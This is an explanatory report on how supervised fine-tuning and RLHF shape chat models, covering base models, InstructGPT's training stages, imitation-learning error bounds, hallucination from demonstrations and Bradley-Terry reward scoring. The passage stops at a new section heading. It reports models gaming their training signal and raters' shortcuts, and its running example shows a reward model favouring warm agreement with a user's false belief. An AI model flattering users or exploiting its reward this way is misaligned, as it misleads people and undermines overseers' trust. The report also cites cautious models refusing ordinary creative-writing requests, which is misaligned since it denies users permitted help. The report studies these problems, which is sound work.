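# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in chat models: demonstrations, rankings and what they teach

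## From text predictor to chat model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model towards behaviour that people prefer, best known for its use in chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare several answers to the same request, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. Developers usually start with a model that can only continue text, train it to imitate complete answers, and then apply RLHF. Together, these two training steps turn the model into one that answers questions. They also affect the manner and content of its answers, including whether it contradicts a user who is wrong.

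### What a base model does

The starting point is a base model, a language model whose only training so far is in predicting text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole text $s$ of $k$ tokens is the product of the probabilities along the way:

$$p(s) = p(s_1)\,p(s_2 \mid s_1)\cdots p(s_k \mid s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})$$

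If three successive tokens get probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the sequence gets their product, 0.18. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that come next in a huge collection of text. To produce new text, the computer draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to do safely what a user asks. It illustrates the difference with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human feedback, began to explain that people went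 to the moon. GPT-3's continuation fits its training, because such a request could easily come from a list of writing exercises, where more exercises are likely to follow.

Much newer base models do the same. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) collected cases they call completion traps. One prompt asked for an original solution to the problems of Clara, a student with a part-time job and a heavy course load. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 added another question, about how she could decide what to do. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 added marking rules and promised partial credit for good ideas, as though the prompt came from an exam paper. Coding prompts that ended with the mark that closes a block of code often produced nothing, probably because that mark often ends a document.

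Base models also have difficulty stopping in the right place. A base model can predict the end of a document, but it has no special token for the end of its own turn in a conversation, as *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) points out. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two older base models, given requests in a question-and-answer format, often went on to write further questions and answers, so the output had to be cut.

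Chat models have the opposite trouble and often respond to text they are meant to continue. Researchers wanted machine-written continuations of existing English and Czech texts for *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025). Unless a prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, the chat models tended to analyse the text, summarise it or answer questions about it. When Cheng and colleagues gave chat models unfinished sentences, the models often commented on the scene or asked what the user wanted.

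Another, less visible mismatch is that even a perfect predictor of human writing would reproduce people's mistakes. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* gives the example of a model that makes up facts when it is unsure because it has learned to predict what a human would say. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, calls the aim of next-token prediction "misaligned" because it differs from the aim of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

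Base models vary in how readily they answer questions, though, and some need only a cue. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 competition mathematics questions and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each output answered the question or continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered the bare questions least often of the models tested. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the researchers put the question in a template, which is text that presents it as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had included question-and-answer text in the original training data. The term "base model" therefore describes how a model was made, while its behaviour depends on the text it was trained on.

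### Policy, response and reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and learns from a number that grades them. When it is applied to language models, a *response* is one complete answer to a prompt, which is the text the model receives. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A *reward* is a number that grades a response to a particular prompt, and higher numbers mean better responses.

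A language model is already a policy, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set out. Fix the prompt $x$ as the beginning of the text, and the probability of a response $y$ of $n$ tokens is again a product of next-token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Reinforcement learning adjusts the existing model's parameters so that responses with a high reward become more probable and others less so. In the usual set-up for chat models, each episode consists of one prompt, one response from the model (the policy) and one number as the reward. The reward applies to the whole response, with no indication of which sentence earned it.

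The policy also has no source of information about what its developers want other than the reward. While Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to write text with positive sentiment, a bug in their code reversed the sign of the reward. The bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that normally keeps the text natural, so the output stayed fluent. Because the instructions had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model quickly learned to write nothing else, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

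This report uses one example from here on. A user writes, "I'm fairly sure the Great Wall can be seen from the Moon. How wide is it?" The belief is false. Response A corrects it and helps with the question. Response B agrees warmly and helps with the question. Response C corrects the belief curtly. Suppose that after the model has learned to imitate good answers, its policy gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2. These numbers are invented, and limiting the example to three responses is a simplification, because a real policy spreads its probability over more responses than anyone could list.

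With these probabilities, the model would agree to something false in about thirty of every hundred such conversations. Further training can lower the probability of B, and because the total stays at 1, whatever B loses must go to A or C. Training can also raise the probability of B if the reward favours warm agreement. Ouyang and colleagues report that this problem occurs in practice, as InstructGPT could still fail to notice false premises in instructions.

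### The three stages

InstructGPT is the historical example of the method. Ouyang and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three stages. The first stage is imitation, and the second and third make up RLHF proper.

In the first stage, the contractors wrote demonstrations, complete responses for the model to imitate, for about 13,000 training prompts. GPT-3 was then trained further to predict the demonstrations token by token, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The procedure is the same as in pretraining, but the text now consists of requests followed by good answers, so the most probable continuation of a request is an answer to it.

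Prompts of this kind were scarce at first, because GPT-3's customers had learned to phrase their requests as text to be continued and seldom sent plain instructions. The contractors wrote the earliest prompts themselves. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with a few worked examples, and some were based on the uses people had listed when applying for access to OpenAI's models. Later prompts came from customers trying an early InstructGPT model on OpenAI's test page. Over 96% of the data was in English.

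In the second stage, raters (people who rank or grade responses for training) judged responses instead of writing them. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so each ranking supplied between 6 and 36. In the running example, a rater who orders A, B and C supplies three. The stage used about 33,000 training prompts. A separate model, the reward model, learned from the comparisons to give any response a single score, so that the responses raters preferred tended to score higher.

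Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the field for statisticians, give three reasons not to simply collect more demonstrations. Good demonstrations are slow and expensive to write, qualities such as tone, harmlessness and creativity are hard to capture in a single correct response, and people often find it much easier to choose between two candidates than to write an ideal answer from scratch. The mix of requests in InstructGPT's data supports this. Contractors classified about 57% of the prompts as open-ended writing or brainstorming. One illustrative prompt is a request for a story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal, and nobody can write a program that checks whether such a story is good.

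The third stage needed no new human judgements. It used about 31,000 prompts from customers. The policy began as a copy of the SFT model and produced a response to each prompt, which the reward model scored. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the policy towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model. The method is practical because the reward model can score far more new responses than people could rank. However, the policy trains on a prediction of what raters would prefer, and that prediction can be wrong about responses unlike those the raters saw.

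One remedy is to repeat the second and third stages by sampling responses from the improved policy, having raters rank them, fitting a new reward model and training again. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons were between responses from SFT models.

According to OpenAI, the three stages together used less than 2% of the computing power and data that went into the original training on text. OpenAI took this as a reason to think that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. This is an inference from the budget, not a measurement of what the model learned, but it fits the later finding that some base models answer mathematics questions as soon as a template cues them.

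### From video games to ChatGPT

Learning a reward from human comparisons predates chat models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. People chose between short video clips of the agents' behaviour.

Ziegler and colleagues brought the idea to language models two years later, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In their simplest task, the model continued a passage from a book with either positive sentiment or vivid physical description. Raters picked the best of four continuations. Training on 5,000 such choices was enough for raters to prefer the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description.

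Summarising went less smoothly. After 60,000 choices by raters, the models had become what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant opening remarks. Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the untrained model. But the raters also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, and the researchers did not. OpenAI suspected that raters in a hurry were choosing whatever looked copied. The problem, which was a surprise in 2019, came from the instructions, which told raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying.

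In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried summaries again, this time of posts on the social network Reddit. They hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour and kept checking how well the contractors' judgements matched their own. OpenAI reports that a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback outperformed one with 12 billion trained only to imitate human summaries. The contractors also preferred the smaller model's summaries to those that Reddit users had written of their own posts.

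InstructGPT applied the same method to nearly anything a customer might ask. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters, as many as the largest GPT-3. When raters compared the two, they preferred InstructGPT's response 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. GPT-3 did better with a few-shot prompt, which puts examples before the request to get the model to follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour searching for a good one, but raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. The result that drew the most attention was that raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

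Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favored InstructGPT, because the test prompts came from people who were using InstructGPT models and wrote for them. But the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. A separate group of raters who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the models were not merely fitting the taste of their own raters. All these percentages measure preference, so they don't show how often the preferred response was true.

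ChatGPT followed later in 2022. According to OpenAI (2022), it was trained with the same methods as InstructGPT, but OpenAI collected the data slightly differently. For the demonstrations, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. For the rankings, OpenAI took random messages from trainers' conversations with the chatbot, sampled several alternatives to each and had trainers rank them. It repeated this process several times.

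Liu, Shi and Sun's 2026 survey still presents the three stages as the standard account of the method, but developers now have many variants. Some variants train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and some use another AI model as the judge. Others use rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 reasoning model, was trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without demonstrations.

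## Learning from demonstrations of complete answers

Like the original training on text, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works by reducing a number called the loss. For a demonstration with a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $n$ tokens, the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the response's tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

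Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 give a loss of about 1.7. The loss would reach zero only if the model gave the demonstrated response a probability of 1. Developers train the model on thousands of demonstrations in small batches, adjusting the parameters after each batch to reduce the loss.

### What one demonstration changes

The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, determines the adjustment. Its effect is easiest to see at the model's output. The model computes a raw score $z_v$, known as a logit, for every candidate token $v$, and converts the logits into probabilities $p_v$ that add up to 1. If the demonstrator's next token is $y_t$, the loss at that position depends on the logits like this:

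$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_{y_t})}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} p_v - 1 & \text{if } v = y_t \\ p_v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training raises the demonstrated token's logit, and raises it more if the token's probability was low. It lowers every other logit in proportion to the probability its token already had.

In the Great Wall example, we can treat each of the three responses as a single token, with probabilities of 0.5 for A (the friendly correction), 0.3 for B (the warm agreement) and 0.2 for C (the curt correction). If someone demonstrates A once more, a step of size 1 adds 0.5 to A's logit and subtracts 0.3 from B's and 0.2 from C's, and the new probabilities are about 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. B becomes less likely, which is good, but so does C, which is true and merely abrupt. B's probability would have fallen by the same amount if B had been true.

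The loss also does not weight the features of A itself by importance. A corrects the user, sounds friendly, has a certain length and opens with a certain word, and training raises the probability of all of these together. A comma and a digit in the wall's width each count as one token. The model can learn that the correction matters more than the opening word only from many demonstrations in which the two vary separately.

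Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explains the limitation using learning theory. Demonstrations supply only positive feedback, so a negligent teacher who leaves out important examples can lead a learner to the wrong rule, and the learner has no way to find out. A learner who can propose an answer and be told it is wrong is much harder to mislead.

Demonstrations also never include the model's own mistakes. During SFT the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's preceding tokens, but in use it predicts each token from its own. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (Chang, Brantley and colleagues, 2023) lists this as one of two mismatches in supervised training. The other is that training minimises the loss, while users care about the quality of the answer.

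### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

In robotics, learning to copy an expert's action in each situation is called behaviour cloning. SFT is behaviour cloning with tokens as the actions. The method's best-known weakness appeared in the late 1980s in ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from a human driver. The driver never strayed far from the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of how to get back to it.

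Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose a task has $H$ steps, each worth at most 1, and the learner has a probability $\epsilon$ of departing from the expert's action at each step. Write $J(\pi^*)$ for the expert's expected total and $J(\hat\pi)$ for the learner's. Then, up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\}$$

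In the informal derivation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), the learner makes its first error at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If it never recovers, it loses the reward from the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. Adding up these losses over all $t$, weighted by their probabilities, gives an expected loss that grows with the square of $H$ while errors are rare.

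If a model has a 0.1% chance of a slip at each token, the chance of at least one slip in a 500-token response is $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%. If a slip spoiled its own token and every later one, a 500-token response would have about 107 spoiled tokens on average. A 1,000-token response would have about 368, roughly three and a half times as many for twice the length. If a slip spoiled only its own token, the averages would be half a token and one token.

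One remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, which lets the learner act and asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner gets into. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), DAgger replaces the factor $H^2$ with $\mu H$, where $\mu$ reflects how much damage a single mistake can do. This is a large improvement if mistakes are easy to undo. But $\mu$ can be arbitrarily large, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* finds that in the worst case, asking the expert is no better than behaviour cloning.

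The worst case describes text poorly, though. The 39% figure is calculated as if every token were equally risky and slips were independent, but in most responses the risk is concentrated in a few places, such as a name, a date or the first step of a calculation. Unlike ALVINN, a base model has also been trained on plenty of writing that goes wrong and then recovers, including people correcting themselves in mid-paragraph, so a clumsy phrase early in a response needn't spoil the rest.

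When mistakes in a response depend on each other, the response can be worse or better than if they were independent. In a 2023 talk summarised by The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said that chat models make false statements partly because they continue their earlier mistakes. A response that begins by agreeing that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon is likely to go on to explain why.

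There is also a theoretical objection. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the same form of loss that SFT uses. With $n$ demonstrations from an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}\big) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

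The left side measures how far the learner's complete sequences differ from the expert's, and the right side doesn't depend on the length of the task. This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound, which takes the error per step as given and limits how much worse the learner can perform as a result. Here the error over the whole sequence shrinks as demonstrations are added, so the error per step must be correspondingly small in long tasks. The guarantee doesn't apply directly to chat, because a person who answers the same question twice will write two different answers. Still, the quadratic bound alone is weak evidence that long responses from an SFT model must deteriorate.

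### A worse loss and better answers

Loss and quality diverged when Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's first stage. They trained for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. The loss on validation data (demonstrations held back from training) began to get worse after the first epoch. This is normally the signal to stop, because the model has started to memorise its training examples. But they found that further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and people's preference ratings, so they chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score on held-back prompts.

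A model can have a higher loss on new demonstrations than another model and still give fewer bad answers. Suppose there are ten equally good ways to word an answer, and demonstrators use each of them equally often. One model gives each wording a probability of 0.08 and bad answers a total of 0.2. Its average loss on new demonstrations is about 2.5. A second model gives one good wording 0.9, each of the other nine 0.01, and bad answers a total of 0.01. Its average loss is about 4.2, because nine times out of ten the demonstrator uses a wording that the model gave only 0.01. But it gives a bad answer one time in a hundred, compared with one time in five for the first model.

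The validation loss measures how well a model predicts one person's exact words, but users care whether the response is good. Goldberg considered a related argument against SFT, that it penalizes a model for any departure from the demonstrator's phrasing, even a harmless one. He was not convinced that this mattered much, since supervised training works well in practice. InstructGPT's results fit his view, but they also show that developers can't rely on the loss to decide when to stop training.

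Ouyang and colleagues chose their SFT model using a reward model rather than the loss, which introduces a different bias because raters' preferences then influence even the imitation stage. Neither the loss nor the ratings directly measure whether the model has begun to make things up.

### The argument that demonstrations teach guessing

A correct demonstration can teach a bad habit if the model doesn't know the facts in it. Schulman made this argument in his talk, and Goldberg's essay spells it out. "Knowing" a fact here means that the model can produce it from what it learned in its original training. The argument runs as follows:

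1. A base model has stored some facts and not others.
2. SFT mostly teaches the model how to use its stored facts. It is a poor way to add new ones.
3. The people who write demonstrations put in what they know or can look up. They can't see which facts the model has stored.
4. When a demonstration contains a fact the model knows, training strengthens a useful habit, which is to retrieve the fact and state it.
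5. When the model doesn't know the fact, it can reduce the loss by memorising that one answer, which helps with no other question, or by becoming more likely to produce something of the right kind, such as a plausible name or number.
6. Developers want what the model learns from demonstrations to carry over to new questions. What carries over from the unknown facts is guessing.

Schulman's example was a question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. The correct answer is "Solo", but a model with no stored information about the film learns from this demonstration to name a film anyway. Similarly, a demonstrator might look up the width of the Great Wall and include it in an answer. This teaches a model to report the width if it has stored the figure, and to make one up otherwise.

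Conversely, if a demonstrator says "I don't know" about something the model does know, the model learns to withhold it. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) had already described both directions of this mismatch. People rarely ask questions about common sense, because they have it. A model with less common sense that copies them will ask just as rarely and fill the gaps with guesses. Gao was concerned that the output would give no sign that anything was missing. Even when no information is missing, a model that is worse than its demonstrator at mental arithmetic will copy how often the demonstrator uses a calculator, and so will use one too rarely.

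Schulman and Goldberg both concluded that reinforcement learning was needed. A model can learn from demonstrations how to express doubt or question a premise, but in Schulman's view it can't learn from them when to do so, because that depends on the model's own knowledge. Scoring the model's own answers penalises bad guesses, so the model can learn the limits of its knowledge, but only if the scorer can recognise a bad guess.

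One reader of Goldberg's essay asked why a model whose parameters all change during SFT shouldn't learn the new facts, as it did in its original training. Another pointed out that in Ouyang and colleagues' results the SFT models made things up less often than either GPT-3 or the models after reinforcement learning. Those results are limited evidence against Goldberg's argument, because they come from tasks such as summarising, in which the response should use only the text supplied, while the argument concerns questions that a model has to answer from memory.

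### Experiments with new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the first objection by experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. The researchers trained a base version of Google's PaLM 2 on short factual questions. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question 170 times with varying worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. For example, when asked "Where is Benedict located?", the model offered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County. About 36% of the facts were unknown.

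They then trained versions of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When accuracy on development questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown facts did almost no harm, but they lowered accuracy as training continued. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the best-known test questions correctly at its peak, but 55.8% after 50 epochs. Training on unknown facts of one kind, such as where places are, also lowered accuracy on questions of other kinds, such as who founded a company.

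A model can learn new facts in SFT, but it learns them slowly and gets worse at recalling facts it already knew. When this harm begins matters for InstructGPT, which was trained for 16 epochs. Epoch counts don't transfer from one model and dataset to another, but a developer who keeps training because ratings are rising could well pass that point.

Gekhman and colleagues took the spread to other kinds of question as a sign that the model had learned to answer without support from its knowledge, but later work makes that less certain. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues taught models which countries imaginary places belonged to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. If the harm came from practice in answering without knowledge, both sets should have caused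 it. But after a million invented facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 percentage points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes. In a smaller test with 10,000 facts, the losses rose step by step as the names became more like real ones. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts damage old ones mainly by interfering with the stored representations of similar names.

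That explains why models forget but doesn't settle whether they guess, since these experiments measured only whether a model could still answer questions it had previously answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Kang and others (2024), who found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses given to unfamiliar questions in their training examples.

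*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the argument in ordinary chat data. The researchers split crowd-written demonstrations into individual claims and tested whether Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters, could recall each factual claim when asked about it in five differently worded questions. About a fifth of the claims failed the check, so even everyday demonstrations contain many claims that a small model can't recall. The researchers then built three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only which factual claims stayed in the answers. After training a model on each set, they asked it for short biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

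| Known share of the factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Supported share of all claims made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three versions of the model were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose answers stuck to known facts often refused afterward. This is consistent with the guessing argument. When answers contain only what the model knows and refusals cover the rest, the examples show when to answer and when to refuse. Unknown facts in the answers make that distinction less clear. Including half as many unknown facts did about as much harm as including the full amount. The test used one model and one small dataset, and the answers in the all-known set also contained somewhat more claims on average.

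The result also weakens Goldberg's conclusion that only reinforcement learning can solve the problem. He assumes that developers don't know what the model knows, but Becker and colleagues measured this. Relabelling can also reduce wrong answers. Without it, Gekhman and colleagues' model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. When they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers therefore fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

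Caution has other drawbacks. Becker and colleagues' main cautious model, trained on all the demonstrations with unknown claims removed, refused 30 of the 541 prompts in a test of instruction-following. Most of the 30 were requests for creative writing, which hardly depends on stored facts.

Later training stages can also shift the boundary between answering and refusing. Becker and colleagues tested three public versions of OLMo 3, an open model, on the same biography task. The SFT version refused 9 of the 500 requests, and 31% of its claims were supported. After training on comparisons, the model refused 200 requests, and 46% of its claims were supported. After a further stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it refused 229, and 52% were supported. On a second test with a wider range of subjects, the share of supported claims hardly changed. These results partly agree with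 Schulman's expectation, though *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the effect of RLHF on hallucination as still under debate.

Demonstrations can't be the whole explanation in any case, because base models make false statements before anyone fine-tunes them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem to the original training. Where a model can't distinguish true statements from false ones, they argue, some errors follow statistically. Later training and tests then keep the errors alive by rewarding guesses. Vempala, one of the paper's authors, suggested a different scoring rule in a talk of the same title, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and a penalty for an error. With a penalty of $c$ and a probability $p$ of being right, a guess is worth $p-(1-p)c$ on average, so it pays only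 if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and no penalty for a wrong answer, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing is better only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and if it loses 3 points, only when the chance is above 75%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no such threshold, because it trains the model to give the demonstrated answer whether the model's chance of knowing it was 90% or zero.

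### Whether the demonstrator is a ceiling

Lecture slides from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, say that when a model learns by copying people, "The student can't do better than teacher." This is nearly right as a description of the loss. With unlimited demonstrations, the loss is lowest when the model gives each response exactly as often as the demonstrators do. If 30% of demonstrators believed the Great Wall was visible from the Moon, the best imitator would say so 30% of the time.

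In practice the limit is looser, because a model learns from many demonstrators and doesn't have to reproduce their disagreements. If 70% of demonstrators are right on every question, a model that learns these proportions and always gives its most probable answer would be right every time, and so better than a typical demonstrator. This works when errors are scattered, but not when most demonstrators share a misconception.

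Much of the model's ability also comes from outside the demonstrations. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that in SFT, models mostly learn to use knowledge they already have, and that the choice of examples affects how well they do it. The best training set in their study consisted of facts the model got right only some of the time, and it produced 43.6% accuracy overall, compared with 40.5% for facts the model always got right. A demonstrator who writes one good answer about geography can therefore help the model use its knowledge of places the demonstrator has never heard of. But Gao points out that a model that knows more than its demonstrator can also learn to ignore the extra knowledge, so its decisions are no better than the demonstrator's.

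Scoring a model's own responses lets it surpass its demonstrators in principle, because a response can score higher than any demonstration. Ouyang and colleagues set the scale of their reward model so that the demonstrations averaged zero, so any policy with a positive average beats the human writers by the reward model's estimate. Earlier work on summarising at OpenAI had shown that people could prefer a model's summaries to human ones. Chang and colleagues also used an SFT model to guide another model's reinforcement learning on film reviews, sentence-writing and summaries, and the second model ended up better than the first.

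Demonstrations written by another model raise the limit on answer quality if that model is better than the available human writers, but they don't remove the mismatch between what the writer knows and what the trained model knows. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on a larger one's answers, as in the 2023 Alpaca recipe, would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more, because it lacks many of the facts in the answers it copies. Goldberg added that it might learn to decline questions that it could answer but its teacher couldn't.

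Kaplan and colleagues later trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 15,000 Alpaca examples. Another AI model, acting as judge, preferred its responses 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8% for the base model. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 percentage points below its peak, but only 2.6 points below its starting level. When they updated only the network's attention layers, accuracy ended 4.3 points above the starting level, and the preference rate still rose to 47.2%. The loss of factual accuracy was thus modest and largely avoidable. But they did not compare Alpaca with human-written demonstrations or test how often the model guessed about things it had never known.

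Becker and colleagues found no gain from training a model on demonstrations it had written itself, even though these should contain only facts it has already learned. The share of supported claims in the resulting biographies was 34%, compared with 36% after training on human-written answers. A base model's answers include false statements, and training on those answers can reinforce them. When the researchers first checked the model's answers against Wikipedia and kept only the supported claims, the share rose to 42%, although the biographies contained fewer supported claims in total.

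## Turning rankings into a score

Comparing responses is easier than grading them, just as it is easier than writing them. A rater who grades the friendly correction of the Great Wall belief (response A) on a scale from 1 to 7 has to decide what a 5 means and keep to that meaning across hundreds of unrelated prompts. Two raters may also grade the same response differently. Someone who sees A next to the curt correction (response C) only has to decide which is better.

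Reinforcement learning needs a number for every response, though, including responses that no rater has seen. Developers therefore have to convert many judgements that one response is better than another into scores.

### From one ranking to many comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank several responses at once because this was a faster way to collect comparisons. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but these contain less information than 36 independent ones because some follow from others. If a rater puts B above A and A above C, then B must be above C. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so identifying one ordering takes about 18.5 yes-or-no answers, roughly half of 36.

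This overlap caused trouble when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. Each response in a ranking of nine could then take part in eight separate adjustments of the reward model, and the model overfitted in a single pass through the data, memorising its training examples and doing worse on new ones. They fixed this by treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a single item in the small batch of examples used for each adjustment. The reward model scores each of the nine responses once, and all 36 differences between pairs of scores contribute to the same adjustment. This needed much less computing, and the resulting model predicted held-back comparisons much better.

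### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual link between comparisons and scores is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor $i$ a positive strength $s_i$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

A competitor twice as strong as its opponent wins two times in three. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so we write the strength as $s_i = e^{r_i}$ and let the network supply the score $r_i$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

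$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The odds that $i$ wins are the probability that it wins divided by the probability that it loses. Here they equal $e^{r_i}/e^{r_j}$, and taking logarithms leaves

$$r_i - r_j = \log\frac{P(i \succ j)}{1 - P(i \succ j)}$$

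The difference between two scores is the log-odds that one response beats the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, a difference of 1 means a 73% chance for the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 2 means 88%.

In the Great Wall example, suppose, again with invented numbers, that raters prefer the warm agreement (B) to the friendly correction (A) in 60% of comparisons, and A to the curt correction (C) in 80%. The odds that B beats A are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41. The odds that A beats C are 80 to 20, or 4, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. If we set C's score to 0, A gets 1.39. Adding the unrounded logarithms gives B 1.79, the highest score, although B is the only false response of the three. The model predicts that B beats C with a probability of $\sigma(1.79)$, or 86%, although we never used a comparison between the two. Multiplying the odds gives the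 same result, since 1.5 times 4 is 6, which means B should win six times in seven.

Multiplying odds along a chain relies on the strong assumption that every response has a place on a single scale of quality. Suppose raters preferred B to C only 70% of the time, perhaps because the curt reply makes the user's error harder to miss. No set of three scores fits all three percentages. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores are about 0 for C, 1.03 for A and 1.17 for B. The model then predicts that raters prefer B to A 54% of the time, A to C 74% and B to C 76%. The true figures are 60%, 80% and 70%, so each prediction is off by about six points. If preferences ran in a circle, with each response beating the next 60% of the time, the best fit would give all three the same score. The model also treats a 60% preference the same way whether raters disagree with each other or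 are each unsure.

### Fitting the reward model

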